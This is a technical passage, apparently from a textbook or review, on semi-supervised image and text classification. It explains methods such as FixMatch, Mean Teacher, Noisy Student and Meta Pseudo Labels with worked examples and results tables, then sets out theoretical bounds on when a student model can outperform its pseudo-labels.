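Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, replaced slight noise with heavy augmentation. Their method, UDA, uses a procedure called RandAugment that applies randomly chosen operations to an image, such as rotating it, skewing it or inverting its colors. The network first predicts a label for a lightly altered image. If its confidence is high enough, it then trains on a heavily altered version of the image, with the sharpened prediction as the target. The table shows the error rates on CIFAR-10 with different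 augmentations:

| Augmentation | 50,000 labels, supervised | 4,000 labels, UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of the image) | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |

The choice of augmentation made a difference of about 1 percentage point when all the images were labeled, but nearly 7 points when most were unlabeled.

Xie and colleagues explain this with a graph like the one Blum and Mitchell used for web pages. Two images are connected if an augmentation can turn one into the other, and labels spread along the connections as before. Augmentations that reach more images leave fewer components. With 40 random labels, the same formula gives a 96% probability that the learner can't work out an image's label if the images form 1,000 equal components, and about 1.5% if they form ten.

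The argument fits real images only loosely. No series of rotations and color changes turns one cat into a different cat, so the network has to connect the two by generalizing. The proof also assumes that altered images could occur naturally, which is doubtful for a skewed photograph with inverted colors.

MixMatch (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) averages the predictions for two lightly altered copies of an image and sharpens the average. It then blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 80% cat and 20% dog gets the target 0.8 cat and 0.2 dog. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, MixMatch had an error rate of 11.08%, compared with 36.03% for virtual adversarial training.

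### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, simplified these methods by combining heavy augmentation with ordinary pseudo-labels. FixMatch processes each unlabeled image as follows:

1. Alter the image weakly, by shifting it up to 12.5% in each direction and flipping it half the time.
2. Predict the class probabilities.
3. If the largest probability is at least 0.95, make that class the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image for now.
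4. Alter the original image strongly, using RandAugment or a similar procedure followed by Cutout.
5. Train the network to predict the pseudo-label from the strongly altered image.

For a batch of n unlabeled images, the loss is

unlabeled loss = (1/n) Σ 1[max q ≥ 0.95] × (−log p(ŷ | strong version))

Here q is the prediction for the weakly altered image and ŷ is its most probable class. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The total loss is the cross-entropy on weakly altered labeled images plus λ times the unlabeled loss. In the experiments, λ was usually set to 1, and a batch had 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images.

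Suppose a small batch has two labeled images, and the network gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The labeled loss is the average of 0.11 and 0.51, or 0.31. The batch also has four unlabeled images:

| True class | Prediction, weak version | Pseudo-label | Its probability, strong version | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat, 0.98 | Cat | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Dog | Dog, 0.97 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.11 |
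| Truck | Truck, 0.80 | None | not used | 0 |
| Dog | Cat, 0.96 | Cat | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The unlabeled loss is 1.82/4, or about 0.46, and the total is about 0.76. The wrong pseudo-label contributes the most because the network gives the wrong class a lower probability when it processes the strongly altered dog. Training on this image pushes the network toward the mistake.

The sum is divided by four even though only three images contribute to it. The unlabeled loss is therefore small early in training, when few predictions reach 0.95. Sohn and colleagues suggest this is why FixMatch doesn't need a gradually rising weight like those of Lee and of Laine and Aila.

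### How accurate and how reliable was it?

FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 (four per class). Networks trained with strong augmentation on the labeled images alone reached about 58% and 35%, respectively.

With so few labels, results varied widely. Across five random choices of labeled images, the standard deviation was 0.33 percentage points with 250 labels and 3.35 with 40. Even with the same 40 labeled images, error rates ranged from 5.46% to 13.32% across five random seeds. With one label per class, accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%. Median accuracy was 78% when the labeled images were the most typical of their classes, but training failed completely with the least typical ones. Finding the typical images required models trained on all the labels, so this was a diagnostic experiment rather than a practical method.

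Smith and Conovaloff (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives on One-Shot Semi-supervised Learning*, examined per-class accuracy with one label per class. In one run, the network classified 94.8% of dogs correctly but no cats. In another run with the same ten labeled images, it classified 93.2% of cats correctly but no dogs. Each time, it had probably merged the two classes under one label, a mistake that is consistent under every augmentation.

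Sohn and colleagues also tested FixMatch with parts removed or changed, using one set of 250 labels. The full method had an error rate of 4.84% on this set. With weak augmentation for both pseudo-labeling and training, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance for ten classes. With strong augmentation for both, training diverged early. Without any augmentation during pseudo-labeling, the network overfitted its own pseudo-labels. Removing Cutout from the strong augmentation and using only Cutout each raised the error rate to 6.15%.

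The threshold had a smaller effect:

| Threshold | Images kept at the end | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Very low thresholds clearly hurt accuracy, but the differences among the last three rows are no larger than the usual variation between sets of labels. Settings unrelated to the use of unlabeled data could matter more. For example, changing the penalty on large weights by a factor of ten could lower accuracy by 10 percentage points or more. Published results from different programs are therefore hard to compare.

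### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed threshold of 0.95 excludes most images early in training and may exclude difficult classes for much longer. FlexMatch, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gives each class its own threshold. It counts the unlabeled images that the network has confidently assigned to each class and divides each count by the largest one. If β is the result for a class, then

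threshold for the class = 0.95 × β / (2 − β)

If 4,000 images count as ships and 3,000 as cats, β is 1 for ships and 0.75 for cats. The threshold stays at 0.95 for ships and drops to 0.57 for cats. Early on, when most images have never passed 0.95, the program divides by the number of those images instead of the largest class count, so all thresholds start low.

On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch had an error rate of 4.97%, compared with 7.47% for FixMatch in the same program. Sohn and colleagues had reported 13.81% for FixMatch with the same strong augmentation. One likely reason for the gap is that Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest error rate reached at any point in training, which makes every method's results look better. On SVHN with 40 labels, FlexMatch raised the error rate from 3.81% to 8.19%. FlexMatch's counts measure progress fairly only if the classes are about equally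 common, and some digits appear in house numbers much more often than others.

*FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also adapts the overall level of the confidence threshold. It sets this level to a running average of the network's confidence on unlabeled images, which starts at 0.1 for ten classes, and then lowers the threshold for classes that the network rarely predicts. If the average confidence is 0.8 and cats receive half as much probability as the most predicted class, the threshold for cats is 0.4. Another term in the loss encourages the network to use all the classes, which directly discourages constant answers and merged classes. With one label per class on CIFAR-10, FreeMatch's error rate was 5.78 percentage points lower than FlexMatch's.

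All these accuracies are dated because they come from small networks that started from random weights, whereas later comparisons include models pretrained on other data. CIFAR-10 also had little room left for improvement by 2021, when Zhang and colleagues' network trained on all 50,000 labels had an error rate of 4.62%. Researchers still study the methods. For example, *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), a paper on data where some classes are much rarer than others, discusses FreeMatch.

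### When the change alters the correct answer

Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. If the augmentation includes such rotations, the consistency loss trains the network to give both digits the same label. In the graph of images, the rotation joins two components that should be separate, and adding more unlabeled digits only strengthens the connection. Sajjadi and colleagues limited rotations of house-number images to 20 degrees in either direction.

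A confidence threshold doesn't prevent this error. FixMatch may correctly label an upright 6 with a probability of 0.99 and then train on the rotated image with the same label, which is now wrong. Inverting colors is harmless for telling cats from trucks but not for telling ripe fruit from unripe. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) notes that choosing augmentations takes knowledge of the subject. That knowledge is a form of supervision, though it isn't included in the label count.

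Sohn and colleagues tested replacing the strong augmentation with methods that require no knowledge of images. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 5.07% to 10.99% when they blended random pairs of images, and to 32.26% when they used virtual adversarial perturbations. *Interpolation-based Contrastive Learning for Few-Label Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) also proposes blending, to avoid augmentations that change an image's meaning.

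Text is harder than images to alter without changing its meaning. A photograph shifted by a few pixels still shows the same animal, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse what it says. Xie and colleagues mainly used back-translation, which translates a text from English into French and back. They had to tune the amount of randomness in the translation carefully. Without any, the paraphrases were accurate but identical, so they added nothing, while too much made them varied but barely readable.

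With 20 labeled film reviews, UDA with back-translation reduced the error rate from 43.27% to 25.23% for a network that started from random weights. For a language model pretrained on general text and then on film reviews, it reduced the error rate from 6.50% to 4.20%. The translation programs had learned from large collections of human translations, so the method relied on far more human work than labeling 20 reviews.

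The right augmentation also depends on the task. To sort encyclopedia entries by topic, Xie and colleagues replaced words that are common across entries and kept the words that distinguish one entry from another. Replacing "not" rarely changes the topic of an entry, but replacing it in a film review could turn a complaint into praise.

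## Why use a separate teacher model?

In the Π-model and FixMatch, the same network supplies the training targets and learns from them, so training can reinforce its mistakes. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, warn that if such targets carry too much weight, the penalty for changing a prediction outweighs the penalty for misclassifying labeled examples, and the network stops learning anything new. They call this confirmation bias. One remedy is to train a student model on targets from a separate teacher model. This helps if the teacher is more accurate than the student, or at least makes different mistakes.

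### Averaging past predictions

In temporal ensembling, which Laine and Aila introduced alongside the Π-model, the targets come from the network's own past. After each pass through the data, the program updates a running average Z of the predictions for each image:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z

Here z is the latest prediction, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older predictions fade. Because Z starts at zero, its early values are too small. To correct this, the program divides Z by 1 − αᵗ after t passes and uses the result as the target for the next pass.

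Suppose α is 0.6 and the network gives an image "cat" probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 in three passes. The averaged targets are then 0.80, 0.55 and 0.73. The drop in the second pass may have come only from dropout or an awkward shift of the image, and averaging reduces its effect.

Temporal ensembling processes each image once per epoch instead of twice, so it trains about twice as fast as the Π-model. On SVHN house numbers with 500 labels, it lowered the error rate from 6.65% to 5.12%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, to 12.16%. It also made training more tolerant of wrong labels. When Laine and Aila replaced 80% of the SVHN labels with random ones, accuracy stayed above 90%.

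The drawback is that each target changes only once per pass. With millions of images, the network may go through thousands of updates before a target reflects what it has learned. If the data arrive as a stream and no image appears twice, there are no past predictions to average.

### Averaging past weights

Tarvainen and Valpola's method, Mean Teacher, averages the network's weights instead. The teacher and student have the same design, and both process every batch, each with its own random noise. The loss combines the student's cross-entropy on labeled images with the squared difference between the two networks' predictions. Gradient descent updates only the student. Each teacher weight then moves slightly toward the matching student weight:

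teacher weight ← α × teacher weight + (1 − α) × student weight

The number α is now called the decay. Suppose it is 0.9 and a certain weight is 1.00 in both networks. An unusual batch pushes the student's weight to 2.00, and the next update brings it back to 1.00, where it stays:

| Step | Student weight | Calculation | Teacher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.9 × 1.000 + 0.1 × 2.00 | 1.100 |
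| 2 | 1.00 | 0.9 × 1.100 + 0.1 × 1.00 | 1.090 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.9 × 1.090 + 0.1 × 1.00 | 1.081 |

The student's weight jumped by 1, but the teacher's never moved by more than 0.1. On SVHN, Tarvainen and Valpola used a decay of 0.99 for the first 40,000 updates and 0.999 after that. The student improves quickly at first, so the teacher's average should quickly discount the student's early weights. Later, averaging over more updates is more useful.

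They compared Mean Teacher with their own version of the Π-model. The table shows error rates:

| Images and labels | Labels only | Π-model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 250 | 27.77% | 9.69% | 4.35% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 12.32% | 4.95% | 3.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 46.43% | 27.36% | 21.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 20.66% | 13.20% | 12.31% |

All three methods used averaged weights when tested, so Mean Teacher's advantage comes from using the average to supply targets during training. The advantage was largest with few labels. It also depended on augmentation. Without shifted and flipped images, Mean Teacher did slightly worse than the Π-model on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, with an error rate of 17.74% compared with 17.08%.

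With a larger network, Mean Teacher's error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels fell to 6.28%. The previous record, 10.55%, came from a smaller network, so the two methods are hard to compare. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Mean Teacher used 10% of the labels and lowered the record from 35.24% to 9.11%. Even the best networks trained on all the labels were then wrong on about 17% of first guesses, so the ImageNet figures are probably top-five error rates, which count an image as correct if its class is among the network's five best guesses. FixMatch later reached a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels than Mean Teacher had with 4,000.

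### Noisy Student

A teacher can also stay fixed while the student trains. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, found in early experiments that methods without a separate teacher worked less well on ImageNet, because a network's first predictions are so inaccurate. Their method, Noisy Student, starts with a fully trained teacher:

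1. Train a teacher on the labeled images.
2. Have the teacher predict class probabilities for unaltered, unlabeled images, with dropout and all other noise switched off.
3. Train a student of the same size or larger on the labeled and pseudo-labeled images. Add noise with RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

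The unlabeled images came from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million. A small network trained on ImageNet sorted them into classes, and Xie, Luong and colleagues kept only images classified with a confidence above 0.3. They took up to 130,000 of the highest-confidence images per class and repeated some images in classes that had fewer. This gave 130 million training images, of which 81 million were distinct.

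The first teacher's architecture had an accuracy of 85.0% on ImageNet. Over three rounds, a larger student reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%. The larger network reached only 85.5% when trained on labeled data alone, so most of the improvement came from the method. The third round also doubled the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images in each batch, so its gain may not be due to the better teacher.

Noise matters because the pseudo-labels are the teacher's own probabilities. A student that exactly copied the teacher would have a gradient of zero on them, as in the earlier example of logistic regression. With noise, the student has to reproduce the teacher's answer to a clean image from a distorted one. Xie, Luong and colleagues tested this with a smaller network as both teacher and student. They removed noise only for the unlabeled images, which left the training on labeled images unchanged:

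| Training | 1.3 million unlabeled images | 130 million unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without augmentation | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise in the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Without the noise, the gain disappeared with the smaller set and fell from 1.1 to 0.3 percentage points with the larger one. Xie, Luong and colleagues suggest that the remaining gain came from the randomness of gradient descent. Adding noise to the teacher also lowered accuracy. With dropout off, a teacher acts like an average of many partial networks, so its labels are better than those of any one of them.

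### Meta Pseudo Labels

A fixed teacher repeats its mistakes throughout a round. In *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), Pham, Dai and colleagues correct the teacher during training by checking how its pseudo-labels affect the student's performance on labeled images. Each step works as follows:

1. The teacher draws a pseudo-label for an unlabeled image at random, according to its predicted probabilities.
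2. The student takes one gradient step toward that pseudo-label.
3. The program calculates the updated student's loss on a batch of labeled images.
4. The teacher's probability for the pseudo-label goes up if the student's step reduced the labeled loss, and down if the step increased it.

Trying every pseudo-label both ways would be slow, so the program estimates the effect from two gradients:

h = η × (g₁ · g₂)

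Here η is the student's learning rate, g₁ is the gradient of the student's loss on the pseudo-label before the step, and g₂ is the gradient of its loss on the labeled images after the step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The teacher then multiplies its own cross-entropy for the pseudo-label by h and takes a gradient step on the result.

Suppose the student has only two weights and g₁ is (2, 1). If g₂ is (1, 1), the dot product is 3, so a step that fits the pseudo-label also reduces the labeled loss, and the teacher's probability for that label rises. If g₂ is (−1, −1), the dot product is −3 and the probability falls. In practice, the dot products ranged from about −50,000 to 50,000. Pham and colleagues therefore replaced them with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which has the same sign but stays between −1 and 1.

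This feedback gives the teacher outside information that averaging can't supply. Mean Teacher uses true labels only to train the student on the labeled images, and never checks whether a pseudo-label helps the student classify them. In Meta Pseudo Labels, the teacher can lower the probability of even a confident, stable pseudo-label if training on it makes the student worse. The student doesn't train directly on labeled images until a short final phase, so its loss on them reflects what it has learned from the pseudo-labels.

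The teacher gets feedback only on errors that affect the loss on the labeled set. If the labeled set had no seminar pages, for instance, labeling seminar pages as course pages might not affect that loss, so the teacher would get no signal to change those pseudo-labels.

Pham and colleagues illustrated Meta Pseudo Labels with 2,000 points in two crescents, only six of them labeled. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labeling started from a poor classifier and misclassified half the points, including some of the labeled ones. Meta Pseudo Labels separated the crescents correctly, and over repeated runs it succeeded much more often than the other methods.

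On ImageNet, Meta Pseudo Labels reached 90.2% with the same 130 million unlabeled images as Noisy Student. But its teacher also trained directly on labeled images and with UDA, the consistency method described earlier, so the student's feedback may not explain the whole improvement. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of feedback better. A large fixed teacher made the initial predictions, and a small network adjusted them using the student's feedback. This adjustment was the only difference from Noisy Student, and it raised accuracy from 85.81% to 86.87% on ImageNet, from 98.22% to 98.56% on CIFAR-10, and from 98.71% to 98.78% on SVHN. The ImageNet figures come from single runs.

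A method can use feedback from labeled examples without a second network. *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) uses one network as both teacher and student to save memory. The network first updates on its own confident pseudo-labels, then makes a second update that depends on how well it now performs on labeled examples.

### How independent is an averaged teacher?

Mean Teacher has two networks, but all the teacher's information comes from the student. *Syn2DRE* (2026), which uses an averaged teacher to extract relationships between entities in documents, makes this explicit by rewriting the update. If both networks start with the same weights and the student uses plain gradient descent, then

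change in teacher weights = −γ(1 − α) × (g₀ + αg₁ + α²g₂ + …)

where γ is the learning rate, g₀ is the student's latest gradient, g₁ is the one before it, and so on. The teacher moves only where the student's past updates take it.

An averaged teacher therefore filters out brief fluctuations but follows lasting changes. If the student's weight in the earlier example had stayed at 2.00, the teacher's weight would have been 1.100, 1.190 and 1.271 after three steps, and would have covered 90% of the distance to 2.00 after 22 steps. With a decay of 0.999, this takes about 2,300 updates, a small fraction of the 180,000 in Tarvainen and Valpola's main SVHN runs. A mistake that persists for much of training therefore has time to enter the teacher's weights, and the teacher then passes it back to the student in its targets.

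*Dual Student* (Ke, Wang et al., 2019) proves that if the student's weights converge, the teacher's weights converge to the same limit. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the two networks' weights approached zero during training. Two networks that started from different random weights and trained separately stayed further apart in both weights and predictions. The paper also follows one misclassified example that Mean Teacher never corrected. When two students interacted during training, one quickly corrected the error by learning from the other.

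Dual Student replaces the averaged teacher with a second student. Penalizing every difference between the two students can pass one student's errors to the other, so each learns from the other only on stable examples. An example is stable for a student if the student gives two slightly altered copies the same label, with high confidence for at least one of them. If an example is stable for both students, the one whose predictions vary less between the copies supplies the target.

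On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labels, Dual Student had an error rate of 15.74%, compared with 18.78% for the best published Mean Teacher result with a similar network. Training two students with a penalty on all their differences gave 17.38%, so choosing what the students exchange also mattered. On SVHN with 250 labels, Dual Student was barely better than Mean Teacher, at 4.24% compared with 4.35%.

Averaged teachers remain common in medical image segmentation, where a network marks the outline of an organ or a tumor. *Decoupled Competitive Framework for Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2025) trains two students and updates the teacher from whichever currently performs better on labeled images. This ties the teacher less closely to either student and lets the true labels influence which weights enter the average.

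Close coupling can also limit how much noise the student can tolerate. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Optimization for Teacher-Student Semi-Supervised Learning via a Pioneer Student*, trained FreeMatch on CIFAR-100 with two labels per class, using a direct copy of the student as the teacher rather than an average. Moving from moderate to very strong augmentation lowered the student's accuracy from 78.46% to 76.27% and made the pseudo-labels less accurate. They then repeated the very strong run with pseudo-labels recorded during the moderate run, and accuracy rose to 78.80%. This suggests that the stronger augmentation had hurt the student by making the teacher's pseudo-labels worse.

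As a remedy, Han, Wei and colleagues add a third network that trains only on heavily altered images and the teacher's pseudo-labels. After a warm-up period, its weights replace those of the student and teacher every 2.5% of training. The researchers argue that without these replacements, the third network would gradually acquire the teacher's biases, even though the two share no weights.

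## How can a student become more accurate than the labels it is trained on?

A student trained on a teacher's pseudo-labels receives wrong labels as well as correct ones. Whether it can correct the wrong ones depends on how they are spread among similar inputs.

Suppose 1,000 inputs form ten groups of 100, with five groups in each of two classes. Inputs in the same group are so similar that the student always gives them the same answer. The labeler mislabels a random 20% of the inputs, so each group has about 80 correct labels and 20 wrong ones. The student can't fit both, so it learns the majority label in each group. It then classifies all 1,000 inputs correctly, even though 200 of its training labels were wrong.

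In the other version, the labeler also mislabels 200 inputs, but these are all the inputs in two of the groups. The student can now fit every label, and it repeats all 200 mistakes.

A student that treats similar inputs alike can average away random label errors, because these don't depend on an input's content. Even if the labeler flipped 40% of the labels, the majority label would be wrong in only about 2% of groups of similar inputs. Smaller groups give less protection, and with five inputs per group, the majority label would be wrong in about 6% of groups even if only 20% of the labels were flipped. Systematic errors depend on the input's content, so larger groups don't help.

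### Expansion under augmentation

Real inputs rarely form such neat groups. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses neighborhoods instead. Two images are neighbors if slightly altering each of them can produce the same picture. The neighborhood of a set of images contains all the neighbors of every image in the set.

A class expands by a factor of c if every small enough set V of its images satisfies

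share of the class in V's neighborhood ≥ c × share of the class in V

unless the neighborhood already covers the whole class. If c is 5, for example, any 4% of the cat pictures have a neighborhood that covers at least 20% of them. The condition resembles expansion between two views, with augmentation in place of the second view. It has to hold for sets up to the size of the labeler's error rate on its worst class. That error rate must be below one third, and c must be above 3.

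The theorem also assumes that the classes are separate. Let μ be the share of images whose true class can change under an allowed alteration, as when a rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Ideally, μ is close to zero.

The student minimizes a weighted sum of two quantities, much as in FixMatch. One is how often it disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and the other is how often an allowed alteration changes its answer. If e is the error rate of the pseudo-labels, the best student satisfies

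student's error ≤ 2e/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

When μ is zero, the bound guarantees that the student is more accurate than its labels for any c above 3. At c = 3, the bound would equal e.

The size of c is limited because a neighborhood can't be larger than its class. If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, the theorem can use a c of at most 5, so the bound is 10% at best. If only 5% are wrong, c can be as high as 20, and the bound falls to about 0.5%. Overlap between classes quickly raises the bound. With 20% wrong labels and a c of 5, each percentage point of μ adds 2.5 points, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement once μ reaches 4%.

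### Why copying a mistake is costly

The proof shows that a consistent student has to contradict many correct labels to copy wrong ones. Suppose e is 20% in every class, c is 5, μ is zero, and the student always gives neighbors the same answer and copies the wrong label on 6% of all images.

The neighborhood of those images covers at least 30% of all images. At most 20% have wrong labels, so neighbors with correct labels make up at least 10% of all images. The student gives these neighbors the same wrong answer, so it disagrees with their labels. It also disagrees with the labels on the 14% of images where it corrects a mistake, for a total of at least 24%. A student that gave every image its true class would be just as consistent and disagree with only 20% of the labels. The student that copied the wrong labels on 6% of images therefore can't be the best one.

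In general, the best student can copy mistakes on at most e/(c − 1) of the images, which is 5% in this example. A similar count shows that the correctly labeled images it gets wrong make up at most another 5%, so its total error is at most 10%.

In the ten-group example, this theorem doesn't apply even when the errors are random. Each group is its own neighborhood, so a set that consists of one whole group doesn't expand. But Wei and colleagues also prove a version in which only sets of mislabeled inputs need enough correctly labeled neighbors. With random errors, the 20 or so mislabeled inputs in each group have about 80 such neighbors, and the bound on the student's error is zero. If the labeler mislabels two whole groups, those inputs have no correctly labeled neighbors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

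### Do real images expand?

We can't check directly from a training set whether a class expands, because its images are too far apart. In a bell-shaped cluster in 100 dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is at distance 1 from the center, two random points are about 1.4 apart. Wei and colleagues prove that any set with up to half of the cluster expands by a factor of at least 1.5, even if only points within 0.1 of each other count as neighbors. But a training set of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no neighbors. The theory therefore relies on the network to generalize, so that if its answers are stable around the training images, they are also stable around the images between them.

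To test the assumption, they used BigGAN, a network that can generate any number of images. They trained a classifier on generated pictures from ten categories, such as dogs, cars and fruit, and it misclassified 6.26% of new pictures. For 200 pictures from each category, they then searched the generator's output for a similar picture that the classifier got wrong. For 20% of the pictures, they found one within a distance equivalent to changing each pixel by an average of 2.4% of its range. The neighborhood of the misclassified pictures was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the set of misclassified pictures itself.

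This result barely exceeds the required factor of 3 and depends on the choice of distance. It also covers only the set of all mistakes, whereas the theorem requires every smaller set to expand as well.

A second test supports the explanation more directly. A student trained on the classifier's pseudo-labels, with virtual adversarial training to keep its predictions stable, lowered the error rate to 4.31%. It also correctly classified 67% of the misclassified pictures the search had found, not counting those nearly identical to their starting picture. The closer a misclassified picture was to its starting picture, the more likely the student was to classify it correctly.

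They also tested how much the consistency penalty adds to ordinary pseudo-labels. A network trained on one collection of images labeled another collection, and a new network learned from those labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on the second collection:

| Labeled images | Unlabeled images | First network | Pseudo-labels only | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 85.4 | 92.3 | 97.6 |
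| MNIST | MNIST-M (digits on colored backgrounds) | 57.3 | 60.7 | 79.8 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 35.8 | 38.3 | 41.7 |

These are the best accuracies reached during single runs, so small differences mean little. The large gain on MNIST-M came even though 43% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, which is more than the theorem allows. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for improvement.

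### Correcting the labels of a crude rule

Some labelers skip most inputs. A rule for sorting film reviews might label a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and skip it if it contains neither. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can outperform such a rule. In pseudo-label correction, the student fixes the rule's wrong labels. In coverage expansion, it classifies reviews that the rule skipped.

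The rule's errors are systematic, so theories of random label noise don't fit this case well. If someone writes that watching a film was "an incredible burden", the rule always labels the review positive.

A student can learn to correct this if it treats paraphrases alike. Replacing "incredible burden" with "horrible burden" keeps the meaning but makes the rule label the review correctly. Lang and colleagues therefore define a review's neighbors as its paraphrases and measure how well the correctly labeled reviews connect to the mislabeled ones. Suppose the student is right on a share g of the correctly labeled reviews in a class. Expansion by c means that at least a share c × g of the mislabeled reviews are neighbors of those reviews. This c is at most 1, so its values aren't comparable with those in Wei and colleagues' theorem.

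Let α be the share of labels that are wrong, D the share of labels with which the student disagrees, and b the share of wrong labels that it corrects. With two classes, every disagreement with a correct label is a mistake and every disagreement with a wrong label is a correction. It follows that

student's error = D + α(1 − 2b)

If D equals α, the student has to correct more than half of the wrong labels to beat the rule.

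A fully robust student gives all neighbors the same answer, so b is at least c × g. This leads to the bound

student's error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

Suppose that α and D are both 0.2. With c = 0.8, c′ is 0.833 and the bound is 0.067/0.667, or 0.10. With c = 0.5, c′ is 0.556 and the bound is 0.178/0.778, or about 0.23. For 1,000 labeled reviews, the worst cases that the theorem allows are:

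| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 800 correctly labeled reviews | 750 | 686 |
| Right on the 200 mislabeled reviews | 150 | 86 |
| Disagreements with the labels | 50 + 150 = 200 | 114 + 86 = 200 |
| Mistakes | 50 + 50 = 100 | 114 + 114 = 228 |

Both students disagree with 200 labels, but one halves the error rate and the other raises it slightly. With these values of α and D, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if c is above about 0.57.

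Real students are never fully robust, because someone can nearly always find a paraphrase that changes their answer. Lang and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to students that, for most reviews, give the same answer to the review and to most of its neighbors. The extended theorem requires that the expansion not depend on a few rare paraphrases. Its bound also rises with the share of reviews on which the student isn't robust. In the example with c = 0.8, a share of 10% would raise the bound from 0.10 to 0.15.

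### Reviews that the rule skipped

Coverage expansion requires connections from the skipped reviews to the labeled ones. If the student is wrong about a skipped review, it is also wrong about that review's correctly labeled neighbors, and so disagrees with their labels. If it is right about a skipped review, it disagrees with the labels of any mislabeled neighbors. Each possible error rate on the skipped reviews therefore implies a minimum amount of disagreement on the labeled ones. For a fully robust student, and if even small sets expand by c in both directions,

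error on skipped reviews ≤ (D − cα) / [c(1 − 2α)]

When α and D are both 0.2, the bound is about 0.08 for c = 0.8 and 0.33 for c = 0.5. When c = 1, this formula and the one for pseudo-label correction both become (D − α)/(1 − 2α). Lang and colleagues show that this expression is the guarantee for co-training when the two views are conditionally independent.

They tested the rule on a standard set of film reviews, where it labeled only about 6%. One student used Sentence-BERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. The other was a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word its own weight. The table shows percentage accuracy:

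| Reviews | Rule | Bag of words | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labeled by the rule | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Positive, labeled by the rule | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Negative, skipped | none | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Positive, skipped | none | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All reviews | none | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The Sentence-BERT student came within eight percentage points of the 89.4% accuracy that the same classifier reached when trained on true labels for every review. It clearly improved on the rule for negative reviews, but its 2-point gain on positive reviews was smaller than the variation between runs.

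### A student that can fit every label

The bag-of-words student learned nothing beyond the rule. It could fit every label by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word no weight. It then copied all the rule's mistakes and classified every review the rule had skipped as negative. The same model reached 84.9% accuracy when trained on true labels, so it wasn't too simple for the task.

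The formula for the student's error shows why fitting the labels perfectly brings no improvement. If D is zero, the student has corrected no wrong labels, so b is also zero and its error is exactly α. To improve on the labels, the wrong ones must be harder for the student to fit than the right ones. Both were equally easy for the bag-of-words student to fit, because it didn't treat "incredible burden" and "horrible burden" alike.

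A network with the capacity to fit every label may still not do so because of how it trains. Lang and colleagues cite work by Stanton and colleagues on students that could have matched their teachers exactly but didn't, possibly because of imperfect optimization. If the label errors are random, training can also stop before the network memorizes them, but this is unlikely to help if whole groups of examples are mislabeled.

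### Measuring expansion on finite data

Two reviews in a sample are almost never paraphrases of each other, so the sample alone shows few connections. Lang and colleagues therefore generated neighbors using a paraphrasing model, which rewrote reviews without the two key words. GPT-4 then added the word that would make the rule give the opposite label. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases that seemed to have changed sentiment.

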